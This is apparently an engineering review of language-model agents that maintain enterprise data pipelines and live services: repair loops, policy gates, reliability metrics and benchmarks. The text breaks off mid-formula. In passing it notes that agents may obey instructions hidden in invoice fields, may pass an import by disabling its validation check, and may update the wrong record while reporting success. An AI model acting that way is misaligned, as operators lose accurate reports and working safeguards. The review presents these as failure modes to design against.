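# Autonomous agents as components of enterprise AI systems: design patterns, failure modes and evidence from production

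## What it means to make an agent part of an enterprise system

An enterprise AI system consists of the data sources, scheduled jobs, trained models, servers and staff procedures that a company uses to turn its records into predictions and decisions. Until recently, people and fixed programs did all the upkeep, but companies now give some of it to agents. An agent is software in which a large language model chooses an action, carries it out through tools (such as a database query or a command that restarts a server), and uses the result to choose the next one. Its ongoing task may be to monitor live services, repair the jobs that move data, clean the data, or retrain and release machine learning models.

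Unlike a chatbot given to an employee, an agent in an enterprise system has other software depending on what it does, often with nobody reading its output in between. The designers of that software assumed that the parts around it would behave predictably. An ordinary system without an agent shows what those parts are and how they fail.

### One model from raw data to monitoring

Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Financial Management System for SMEs*, describe a model that predicts late payment. They built it with Cluee, a startup that makes budgeting tools for freelancers. Each invoice in the raw data has an amount, payment terms and a customer identifier. A preparation step adds features (inputs to the model) from the customer's history, such as the share of earlier invoices paid late, the average delay and moving averages of recent delays. The team then trains a classifier on past invoices,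 counting an invoice as late if it is still unpaid seven days after the due date. They train a separate model for each business and test candidates on invoices held back from training. They release the chosen model behind a web interface that Cluee's platform calls.

A pipeline is a chain of automated jobs that moves data, transforms it, trains models on it or releases software. Monitoring after release relies on telemetry, which consists of the measurements, logs and request traces that a running system emits.

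The predictions are only modestly accurate. On Cluee's own 297 invoices, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5; half of the customers had only one or two invoices on record. On a public IBM dataset of 2,466 invoices, it reached 0.72. The platform flags invoices for the user, who decides what to do. Larger organisations use such predictions to direct more of their work. *Predicting Account Receivables with Machine Learning* (2020) describes a bank that ranks customers by both the money at stake and the probability of lateness, so that its collectors know whom to contact first.

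Many things can go wrong in the system around the model. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes. The table illustrates each class with invented examples from a late-payment system.

| Class of failure | Example | Does a job stop with an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | An import runs twice and duplicates a month of invoices | No |
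| Schema change (columns or data types) | The accounting software renames the customer column | Usually |
| Upstream source change | The bank exports payments weekly instead of daily | No |
| Infrastructure | The training job runs out of memory | Yes |
| Orchestration (the scheduling of jobs) | Feature calculation starts before the payment import ends | Sometimes |
| Model workflow | Training averages delays over a year, the live service over a month | No |

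The right-hand column matters most for what follows. When no job stops, the error is silent, meaning that the result is wrong but raises no alarm because every job reports success. Eshun and colleagues work through a case in which an upstream team renames `customer_id` to `cust_id`, putting fourteen downstream models and two dashboards at risk. A validation check at the point of entry catches the change. Without that check, a program that tolerates missing columns might treat this one as an empty payment history, and every customer would look new, with a clean record. The symptom usually appears several steps from the cause, which slows diagnosis.

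Drift is harder to see, because nothing has broken. It is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how that data relates to the outcome it predicts. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, separate several kinds. Write x for the inputs, y for the true outcome and ŷ for the model's prediction:

- Feature drift is a change in the distribution of x. The business wins larger clients, and invoice amounts rise above anything in the training data.
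- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between x and y. A customer short of cash starts paying everyone two weeks later, while its invoices look exactly as before.
- Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of ŷ. The model used to flag a tenth of invoices and now flags a third.

A team can observe prediction drift immediately, but the drift does not establish that the model has become worse, because perhaps a third of customers really will pay late. To find out, the team needs payment outcomes. With thirty-day terms and a seven-day grace period, it cannot label an invoice issued today as late until 37 days have passed.

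There is little evidence on how well monitoring works under these conditions. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. None of the 94 covered the whole system from data preparation to business outcome.

### From runbooks to language models

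Engineers first repaired such faults by hand, often from a runbook, a written or scripted procedure for handling a known fault. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces how operations then moved from manual work to rules, and later to AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations). A rule fires when a measurement crosses a threshold that an engineer set, such as a disk being 90% full. AIOps tools learn normal operation from telemetry, flag departures from it, and group alerts that probably share a cause, but they did much less to repair faults. Eshun and colleagues cite a survey of more than a decade of these methods, which found that automated repair was the least developed stage.

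Language models let automation do more of the diagnosis. An agent can query metrics, read logs, look up similar past incidents and consult the runbook, as an on-call engineer would. Older methods remain useful alongside agents. Eshun and colleagues propose a repair loop (sold by vendors as "self-healing") that detects, diagnoses, fixes and verifies a fault. In their design, fixed rules handle known failures and agents receive only the ambiguous ones, because of cost, predictability and the risk that a model invents a plausible cause.

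### Scripts, workflows and agents

People use the word "agent" loosely, and the differences decide how much can go wrong. Suppose the nightly import of payments fails.

A script runs fixed commands, such as retrying the import three times and then sending an alert. A workflow is a longer sequence of steps that people fixed in advance. A language model may perform one of the steps, such as assigning the error message to one of the six classes above, but the program determines what happens next. An agent that advises chooses how to investigate. It might compare yesterday's table with today's, notice the renamed column, and give an engineer a diagnosis and a proposed patch. An agent that can act also applies the patch and reruns the import.

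A workflow therefore differs from an agent in who chooses the sequence of steps. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, note that predefined sequences suit work where reproducibility is critical, while plans made at run time can change if, say, a data problem turns up halfway. They mapped 45 data science agents onto six stages of the model lifecycle, from understanding the business problem to deployment and monitoring. Most of the agents focused on exploring data and building models and offered little support for deployment and monitoring, which take up most of the late-payment model's life.

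When an agent advises rather than acts, a person who reviews its suggestions carefully can catch mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this review helps explain why coding assistants have spread despite imperfect reliability. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

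### What engineers expect of a component

A component is a part of a system that other parts can use without knowledge of its internals. Engineers expect it to have defined inputs and outputs, repeatable behaviour, known failure states, and no more permissions than its job requires. They can write much of this as a contract made up of preconditions, which the caller must guarantee; postconditions, which the component guarantees in return; and invariants, which must hold throughout. The standard notation, {P} C {Q}, means that if P holds before command C runs, Q holds afterwards. For the late-payment model, P might require every invoice to have a due date and a known customer, and Q might require the answer to be either "late" or "on time". An invariant might be that the invoice never changes.

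Ordinary code can satisfy Q by construction. With a call to a language model, as Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, point out, Q holds only where the surrounding program checks it. They grade constraints by how firmly the program makes them hold. Take the rule that an agent must not delete invoices:

- If the rule stands only in the prompt, it fails whenever the model errs or some text in its input persuades it otherwise.
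- If code inspects each database command and rejects deletions, the rule fails only through a bug in the check.
- If the agent's database account has no right to delete, the agent cannot break the rule.

Weng and colleagues looked for such constraints at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model and act on its reply. Code doesn't show which checks are missing, so they needed an independent standard. One language-model agent, which did not see the code, derived what each call should guarantee. Another extracted what the code enforced, and human reviewers checked every step. At 82% of the call sites, the program checked something both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of sites met all of theirs. In the coding agent Codewhale, for example, the program checked that a reply contained Python code and then ran it without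 checking that anyone had approved running it.

The test behind the 5.3% figure is strict, because a site fails if it is missing one constraint and the average site had more than five. The sample is also public software, such as coding tools and personal assistants, so it provides little direct evidence about companies' internal operations. The runtime tests are stronger evidence. The team tried 60 mechanisms behind security-relevant gaps, triggered 38 of them, and stopped all 38 with small code fixes.

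Agents weaken some of the four expectations more than others. They weaken the expectation about inputs because they interpret data and instructions with the same mechanism. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that content arriving through an interface can therefore act as a command. For example, an agent could follow a sentence in an invoice's comment field as an instruction.

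An agent's results can vary between runs even under controlled conditions. Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, and both rounding in parallel arithmetic and changes in server load can alter a model's output. Behaviour can also change over longer periods, and Song (2026) observes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that much of this change originates outside the team that owns the agent. An agent may behave differently, with no change to its application code, because the supplier has withdrawn the model version in use, another department has rewritten a policy, or the tables it reads have changed format.

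The largest loss is probably known failure states. A conventional job that fails usually stops with an error that other programs can recognise, but an agent may complete its run and be wrong, as Wang and colleagues stress. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and inspected the databases afterwards. Many failed attempts had made valid changes to the records and ended cleanly. Some had updated the wrong record and reported success.

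Song proposes that an agent label each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty, failed to load or out of date. If a customer's payment history fails to load, the agent must decline to reach a conclusion or pass the case to a person. It must not assume that there were no late payments. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases but has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

Limited permissions carry over best to agents, because they are set in accounts and tools outside the model, but they are harder to choose for an agent than for a script. A script needs exactly the rights its commands use, while the needs of an agent that plans its own investigation are hard to list beforehand, so it is easier to grant broad access. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends that a contract for agents specify the permitted actions and their preconditions,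 and separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. For example, an engineer can undo a patch to a column name but can't take back a payment demand that has already reached a customer's inbox.

### Reliability and repeated trials

Engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition fits agents poorly for now because it assumes a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. For example, an agent that gets a payment import running by switching off the import's validation check has completed the task, but most engineers would call that a failure.

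Researchers therefore use a narrower measure, how often an agent succeeds when given the same task many times. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

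If attempts are independent and each succeeds 90% of the time, five in a row succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59. An agent with a respectable pass@1 of 90% thus has a pass^5 of 59%. In practice nobody knows the true success rate, so *τ-bench* estimates pass^k from n recorded attempts at a task, of which c succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record are all successes. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is 8,568 / 15,504, or 55%. Raising the observed 90% rate to the fifth power gives a slightly higher figure, 59%, because that method overestimates the true value on average.

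The simple multiplication also assumes that every task is equally hard. If an agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass@1 and pass^5 are both 90%. An average pass@1 of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^5 from 59% to 90%. The team running the system can find tasks that always fail and route them to people, but it cannot do this when failures are scattered at random across all tasks.

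Real agents fall in between. Li and colleagues gave each of their 507 tasks to each model 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts (pass@1) and completed 47.53% of tasks all 20 times (pass^20). If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 0.03%, so its successes were clearly concentrated on certain tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 57.37%, only nine points lower, but a pass^20 of 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%. Retrying helps such a model only if something can recognise the successful attempt and undo the others.

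Li and colleagues restored the simulated databases to their starting state before every attempt. The estimates depend on this reset because the formulas assume that earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. In a live system, if an agent's first repair of the payments table goes wrong, its second attempt may start from a table that the first has already altered.

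## The standard design: a loop from alert to verified repair

A failed repair can leave a live system worse off, so an agent that makes changes needs limits on what it may do and checks on what it has done. Eshun and colleagues propose a repair loop that provides these in eight stages, with the work shared among fixed programs, agents and people. Several stages use lineage, the record of which tables feed which models and dashboards.

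| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Telemetry and the results of data checks | An alert | Fixed rule |
| Triage | Alerts | One incident, with a failure class, a severity and a list of what it affects | Fixed rule for known faults, otherwise an agent |
| Diagnose | The incident, logs, lineage and similar past incidents | A probable cause with evidence | Agent |
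| Plan | The probable cause | One action from an approved list, or a report for an engineer | Agent |
| Approve | The proposed action and its risk level | Permission or refusal | Fixed rule, plus a person unless the risk is low |
| Remediate | The permitted action | A changed system and an audit record | Fixed program |
| Verify | The original checks, run again, and recovery measurements | A closed incident or a handover to an engineer | Agent running fixed checks |
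| Learn | The record of the whole incident | An entry in the incident history | Agent or fixed program |

### One incident through the loop

Suppose the column renamed from `customer_id` to `cust_id` arrives in a file that feeds a nightly import. Detection doesn't need a language model, because the validation check finds `customer_id` missing and stops the import with an error.

No fixed rule covers this fault yet, so the alert goes to a triage agent. The agent classifies the incident as a schema change, looks up the downstream models and dashboards, and sets a severity. If the stopped import had also set off alerts in those models, the agent would merge all the alerts into one incident.

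A diagnosis agent then compares the file with the one from the last successful run and notices the rename. It also retrieves a similar incident from four months earlier. Past incidents can mislead, and *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) treats them only as a source of hypotheses that current evidence must still support. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. By that definition, the missing column is a symptom of the root cause, which is the unannounced rename.

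The planning agent may choose only from an approved list of repair procedures. It picks one that opens a pull request (a proposed code change that someone reviews before it takes effect) to map the new name to the old one. The procedure also tells the upstream team that its rename broke the agreed data format. If nothing on the list fits, the agent may only write up the investigation for the on-call engineer.

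The proposed action then reaches a policy gate, a fixed rule outside the agent that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. In the sample policy, rerunning a failed task is low-risk, and the gate allows it up to five times a day per pipeline. Reprocessing a past period's data (a backfill) is medium-risk and needs one person's approval and a diagnosis confidence of at least 0.8. Changing the structure of a database is high-risk, and the agent may only recommend it. The column patch is medium-risk because an engineer can review it as a pull request, so one engineer approves it. The 0.8 threshold helps only if the agent's stated confidence tracks how often it is right. Eshun and colleagues call for such calibration but have not tested it.

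A separate execution program carries out the repair. After automated tests run and the patch takes effect, the program backfills the missing night's data. It also limits how many automated actions each pipeline can have per day, so that one wrong repair cannot set off a long series of further alerts and repairs. It is unclear whether the engineer's approval of the patch also covers the backfill, which the sample policy lists as a separate action.

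A verification agent reruns the check that failed, watches recovery measurements for a set period, and either closes the incident or passes it to an engineer. The agent can miss problems that the checks don't cover. If the upstream team had also switched to new customer numbers when it renamed the column, the column check would pass, but the late-payment model would still find no history for any customer. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) proposes a similar loop in which an engineer writes an acceptance test for each repair while the agent works on a separate branch of the data.

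Finally, the system records the symptoms, diagnosis, action, approval and outcome, and whether a person or only the automatic checks confirmed the recovery. Some recoveries are coincidental, and later diagnoses should give them less weight. If the same diagnosis and repair recur several times, engineers can turn them into a fixed rule.

The stages always run in the same order, so the loop as a whole is a workflow. The agents have some freedom within the stages, mostly in diagnosis, where the agent decides what evidence to look for.

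Few tested systems go as far as this loop does. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models and classified each by what it did in its evaluation, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which advise while a person acts. Six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes from a restricted set. The survey also grades evidence from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested proposal, E1 a benchmark, E2 a replay of past production incidents, E3 a deployment or user study, and E4 a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Neither of the two systems that could make changes had E4 evidence.

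The loop itself would rank at E0. Eshun and colleagues published a one-file demonstration program that runs all eight stages, but they did not test the architecture, which they describe as prescriptive.

### Fixed rules for known faults

In another case, a waiting task hangs because the machine running it has disappeared. The incident history contains three identical failures, and rerunning the task resolved each one. After enough repeats, a fixed rule can rerun the task without calling a model.

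Using rules instead of model calls probably saves little money. Eshun and colleagues estimate, without measurements, that a team with tens of incidents a week would spend tens to hundreds of dollars a month on model calls. The rules' predictability is a better reason to use them. But someone has to write and maintain them, and a rule that reruns hung tasks will also rerun a task that has hung for a new reason, though the daily cap limits the damage.

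Rules can also catch some silent errors. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents build data pipelines and rule-based monitoring checks for signs of corruption, such as a filter that drops 95% of the rows without raising an error. These checks don't require a model call.

An agent can also handle a new fault by writing ordinary code. *Grounded Inference* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent responds to a changed data format by writing new parsing code, which must pass checks in a sandbox before release. That code then processes each night's file without the agent until the format changes again.

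### One agent or several

A single agent with all the tools could handle triage, diagnosis, planning and verification, and Eshun and colleagues accept that this may suit a small deployment. They recommend four agents because a team can then test and improve each one separately, and because a bad diagnosis stays contained. Four agents require more model calls and coordination code, and they add delay. The claim about containment seems doubtful, since the planning agent works from the diagnosis and has no independent view of the fault.

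Many other designs have a coordinator, often called an orchestrator, that divides the task among the specialists and combines their results. Eshun and colleagues don't use one, because fixed branches route each incident according to the class the triage agent gave it.

Specialists sometimes produce better answers from the same information. *GraphMAS* (2026) tested this in graph learning, which makes predictions from networks of linked records. It compared a single agent that received four sources of evidence together with four specialists that worked from the same sources and had their answers combined by a language model. The specialists averaged 80.0% against the single agent's 74.6% on one task and 67.7% against 65.6% on another, with 100 examples per dataset. On one dataset, the single agent won by 83% to 77%. Diagnosis also combines several kinds of evidence, such as logs and lineage,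 but this experiment did not involve repairs or changing systems.

The extra cost can be large. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, expresses it as coordination overhead:

O = (T_MAS − T_SAS) / T_SAS × 100%

Here T_MAS is the computation that the multi-agent system uses, and T_SAS is the computation that the single agent uses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which multi-agent set-ups used roughly 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process), an overhead of about 1,400%. Adding agents did not steadily improve the results. The book recommends writing down a rule for choosing between the existing single agent and the proposed team, then running both on the same tasks. It also recommends checking that the team's agents do separate work, because some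 systems sold as multi-agent operate as a single agent.

An orchestrator helps only if its plan is good and the specialist agents follow it. In *OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that help run buildings, specialists followed the plan about 83% of the time, and accuracy averaged 52.5% when they did. Accuracy was generally lower when they departed from the plan, especially when they left out a tool, but changing only a parameter, such as a setting passed to a tool, raised it by 9.9%. More capable specialists overrode the plan more often, and their accuracy fell when they did. Harder cases may explain part of the difference, since specialists may depart from the plan when a task is already going badly.

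### Events or a schedule

A failed check starts the agents in the repair loop. They make no model calls while every check passes, so their cost grows with the number of incidents, not the number of tables. Salesforce also recommends agents that respond to events. In its reference architecture, each agent is created for a specific task and removed afterwards, so every new agent starts from the latest configuration.

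An agent that waits for alerts cannot find an error that no check covers. An agent that runs on a schedule could look for one, for example by comparing last night's customer counts with those of the past month. But it costs money to run even when nothing is wrong, and a fault may go unnoticed until the next run. Scheduled checks suit drift better than most faults, because a change in distribution shows only across many records. To detect drift, Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane (2026), in *Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service*, compare incoming data with the training data in successive time windows.

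### Separating observation, decision and execution

Dividing the work among components also allows them to have different permissions. *AOI* (2026), a system for diagnosing cloud faults, has an Observer that plans and tracks hypotheses, a Probe that runs read-only commands, and an Executor that makes changes through a gate. A Compressor condenses the raw command output before passing it to the Observer. If the Observer pursues a wrong hypothesis, the Probe may gather irrelevant evidence, but it cannot damage anything.

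The drawback is a loss of information between components. If the Compressor left out the line containing `cust_id`, the Observer would detect that a column was missing but could not find its new name.

Verification also works better when it is separate from the agent that proposed the repair. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* gives the example of file transfers that stall because someone changed access to a shared storage service. An agent system diagnoses the fault and sends the responsible operator a proposed change, a separate service records the authorised change, and an independent test checks whether transfers have recovered. Using a second agent to judge the repair gives less protection because agents may share blind spots, as *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns.

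### What the commercial platforms offer

Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial products using vendors' documents from mid-2026 and scored each capability as none, partial, good or strong. The table shows three of their nine scores.

| Product | Awareness of data quality | Automated repair | Independence from one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie ZeroOps (preview) | Good | Strong | None |
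| ServiceNow | Partial | Strong | None |
| Acceldata | Strong | Good | Partial |
| Dynatrace | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Datadog | Good | Good | Partial |
| PagerDuty | None | Good | Good |
| Monte Carlo | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| IBM Databand | Good | None | Partial |

They conclude that the most autonomous products require the deepest commitment to one vendor. The two products with strong automated repair are also the only two with no vendor independence, plausibly because the vendor runs the systems that the agent repairs. Databricks, for example, runs the jobs, catalogues the tables and records the lineage, so its agent can trace a renamed column to its source and test a fix on cloned data before a user approves it. The agent cannot do this for the parts of a pipeline that run on another company's systems.

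The pattern is weak among the other six products. PagerDuty combines good repair with the highest independence score, because it works with whatever monitoring a company already has. Databand repairs nothing, yet it is only partly independent. The finding therefore rests mainly on two products, and the authors scored one of them from its launch announcement.

Eshun and colleagues assigned all the scores using their own judgment. "Strong" means that a vendor documents a capability and describes its mechanism, so a product could earn that score and still repair faults badly. They also rated their own untested design on the same scale, giving it "strong" for low cost and vendor independence.

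Eshun and colleagues also argue that every platform combines the same five parts: telemetry, a record of how systems depend on each other, a method of inference, an approval gate and a program that carries out actions. "Every" is an overstatement, because Databand has no automated repair, but the platforms share enough parts to support calling the loop a standard design. This overlap also means a company could assemble the parts from open-source tools. Eshun and colleagues think this makes most sense for companies with a mixture of systems, while a company already on Databricks can switch on much of the loop. They regard engineering time as the main cost of building it.

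### Tiers of autonomy and larger designs

Companies can adopt the loop in steps. Eshun and colleagues suggest starting with alerts, an incident record and a diagnosis for the responsible engineer, and adding automated repair only once the diagnoses have proved useful.

Other schemes formalize such steps as tiers. The software news site InfoQ published one with a foundation tier, a workflow tier and an autonomous tier, in which trust, governance and transparency come before autonomy. Rachi's *From Input-Output to Intent* describes the same three tiers in more detail. At the foundation tier, agents use only approved tools and data sources, and the company logs their reasoning. The workflow tier automates predefined processes, for instance by chaining model calls, routing cases or having a coordinator delegate to specialists. At the autonomous tier, agents choose their own approach to a goal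 within fixed boundaries and checkpoints. The repair loop belongs mostly to the workflow tier, although its diagnosis agent works autonomously.

Ranking agent systems on a single scale can hide differences in risk. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* separates how far one agent may go on its own from how many agents a company coordinates. One agent with permission to delete tables could do more harm than ten agents that only read logs, even though the ten rank higher on coordination.

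Salesforce's scheme, which has four maturity levels, is open to this objection. Agents retrieve information at the first level, act within one business area at the second, and act across several areas at the third. At the fourth, many agents work together. Risk probably rises most at the second level, where agents begin to act, so Salesforce calls for dedicated security and monitoring there.

The architecture beneath those levels is much broader than a repair loop. Salesforce adds four layers to the seven that it finds in a conventional company:

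- An agentic layer runs the agents and manages their versions.
- An AI and machine learning layer provides models as shared services.
- A semantic layer records what business terms mean and how data relate to them. It could, for example, record that `customer_id` and `cust_id` name the same thing.
- An orchestration layer coordinates agents, people and fixed programs. Agents settle local steps among themselves, while central software oversees the whole process and enforces company rules.

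Salesforce presents this as its view of what companies will need over the next three to five years, and reports no test of it. Salesforce also sells this kind of software.

In June 2026, Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane described a design in which a central coordinator directs specialist agents that load and clean data, build features, train and evaluate models, release them and watch for drift. They tested a prototype on four generated datasets of 1,800 to 2,600 records. On the three classification datasets, its average F1 score (which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found) was 0.662, compared with 0.652 for a single-agent version and 0.563 for a manually designed pipeline.

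The drift results favour the prototype less. After the team altered one dataset's inputs partway through the stream, the prototype recovered in one time window and the single-agent version in two. But the single-agent version ended with a slightly higher F1 score, 0.676 against 0.667, and the manual pipeline held steady at 0.681.

The prototype also completed all nine stages of the lifecycle, while the single-agent version completed 77.8% of them. That comparison is weak evidence because the researchers set up the alternatives to cover only part of the lifecycle. A larger doubt is whether the test involved agents at all. The researchers name no language model, and the full multi-agent run on the one dataset with published timings took 0.26 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for a series of model calls. The results may reflect better data preparation code and provide little evidence about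 coordination between agents.

### AgentOps: maintaining the agents

Agents that maintain other systems also need maintenance. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) calls this work AgentOps and reserves "AgenticOps" for using agents to maintain conventional systems. It divides AgentOps into monitoring, detecting anomalies, finding their cause and resolving them, much the same loop applied to the agent itself.

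Ordinary monitoring misses many of an agent's faults because a run can finish without an error and still be wrong. In the column incident, the diagnosis agent might stop after finding that a column was missing and never look for the rename, yet its run would appear normal. Wang and colleagues list such premature stopping among the faults of agent systems, along with errors in reasoning, tool use and memory, permission breaches, and poor division of work among agents. A fault may also surface late, as in an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) where an outdated memory used at step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

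Engineers need more than processor and memory measurements to investigate such a fault. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording what the agent observed, what action it proposed, what the policy decided, which tool ran and what happened. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) finds that existing commercial products trace agents' steps and track their costs well but do little to predict whether an agent will stay reliable, a gap that its own product is meant to fill.

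Versioning is harder for an agent than for a script. Engineers can store versions of its prompt, tools and code, but the repair loop's learning stage adds to the incident history after every repair, so the same agent may diagnose the next renamed column differently. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026) argue in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* that restoring an old prompt cannot undo what an agent has learned since release. They propose also storing versions of its accumulated experience, and testing a copy of the agent on unfamiliar cases in a simulated environment before its behaviour drifts too far. Their framework is conceptual, and they illustrate it with two invented customer-support agents.

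Much of the repair work is ordinary software maintenance. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) studied 930 agent bugs from developer forums and code repositories. Only 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. Many others added a missing step, changed a parameter or adjusted library versions (LangChain, a popular library for building agents, had more than 45 releases in 2025). Forum posts probably overrepresent developers who are still building their agents, so the mix of faults in established systems may differ.

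Islam and colleagues also built agents to repair other agents. One proposes a fix, another criticises it, and both can consult repair rules and search the web. Running on Gemini 3 Pro, the pair outperformed earlier methods on a new benchmark of 37 runtime bugs. Each bug comes with a test file that shows whether the fix worked, but a company whose agent has misdiagnosed a fault without any obvious sign must first discover the mistake.

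## Agents that monitor live systems and repair faults

A fault in a live service affects customers at once. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep such services running, and several companies now sell agents that do part of their job. Researchers usually test such agents on microservice applications, which consist of dozens of small programs called services. Each service handles one function, such as payments or the shopping cart, and they call one another over a network. Most tests run the services on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and replaces copies of each one.

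### From an alert to a confirmed recovery

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how a fault spreads. A new release of a payment service keeps adding objects to a cache and never removes them. As memory fills up, the service pauses to free space, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries the slow calls, the retries add traffic, and soon customers wait longer than the company's target allows. Alerts might then fire for payments, checkout and the front page of the website.

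An operations agent has to recognise that these alerts belong to one incident before it investigates. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says its agent Bits AI SRE consults the runbook and past investigations, then forms several possible causes and tests each one against logs, traces, recent changes and other telemetry. In the payment example, memory that has climbed steadily since the release would point to the right cause. The retries may make checkout look worse than payments, so an agent that blames the service with the most alarming numbers would pick the wrong one.

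Next the agent chooses an action. Restarting the payment service would empty the cache and shorten response times for a while, but the fault would return. Rolling the service back to its earlier version removes the cause, but the incident is over only when response times are back within the target and the queues that built up have drained.

### Finding the cause and choosing the repair

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often this happens on 302 incidents in a demonstration shop. For each incident, the paper lists which operations on which targets count as a valid repair. The strongest methods, which combined a language model with a search for relevant material, named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8%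 to 60.3%.

Even when they had identified both the faulty service and the type of fault, the methods that proposed repairs still chose an invalid one in 39.5% to 62.0% of incidents. For example, a method might restart a service that cannot look up another service's network address, when the lookup itself needs repair. The researchers also carried out the repairs chosen by one method, built on a Qwen model, in a live copy of the shop. In 146 of the 302 incidents, the chosen repair was valid and the service recovered.

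Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark measures each ability. The faults affected only six services, and picking the right one is much easier than explaining what went wrong inside it.

### SREGym: one incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of diagnosis. The benchmark, first published in May 2026, has 90 problems, each presenting one incident in a running application. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and run Kubernetes commands. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair and reports when it has finished.

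A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marks the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent. The pass mark is seven. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program marks the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times with four combinations of agent and model. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Stratus is a specialist operations agent. They then repeated the test with irrelevant faults in the background. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without these faults, then with them.

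| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Diagnosis success thus ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and repair success from 40.4% to 78.5%.

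The irrelevant faults were small disturbances that cleared up without help, such as the restart of an unrelated service or a few lost network packets. The benchmark started two of them at random every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. These disturbances made all four combinations worse at diagnosis. When Clark and colleagues read the agents' logs, they found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the real fault. Some agents found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were already investigating. Repair performance declined less, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which lost 17 points.

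Repair can hold up because an agent doesn't always need the right diagnosis. Write D for a correct diagnosis and M for a successful repair (mitigation). Then:

P(M) = P(D) × P(M | D) + P(not D) × P(M | not D)

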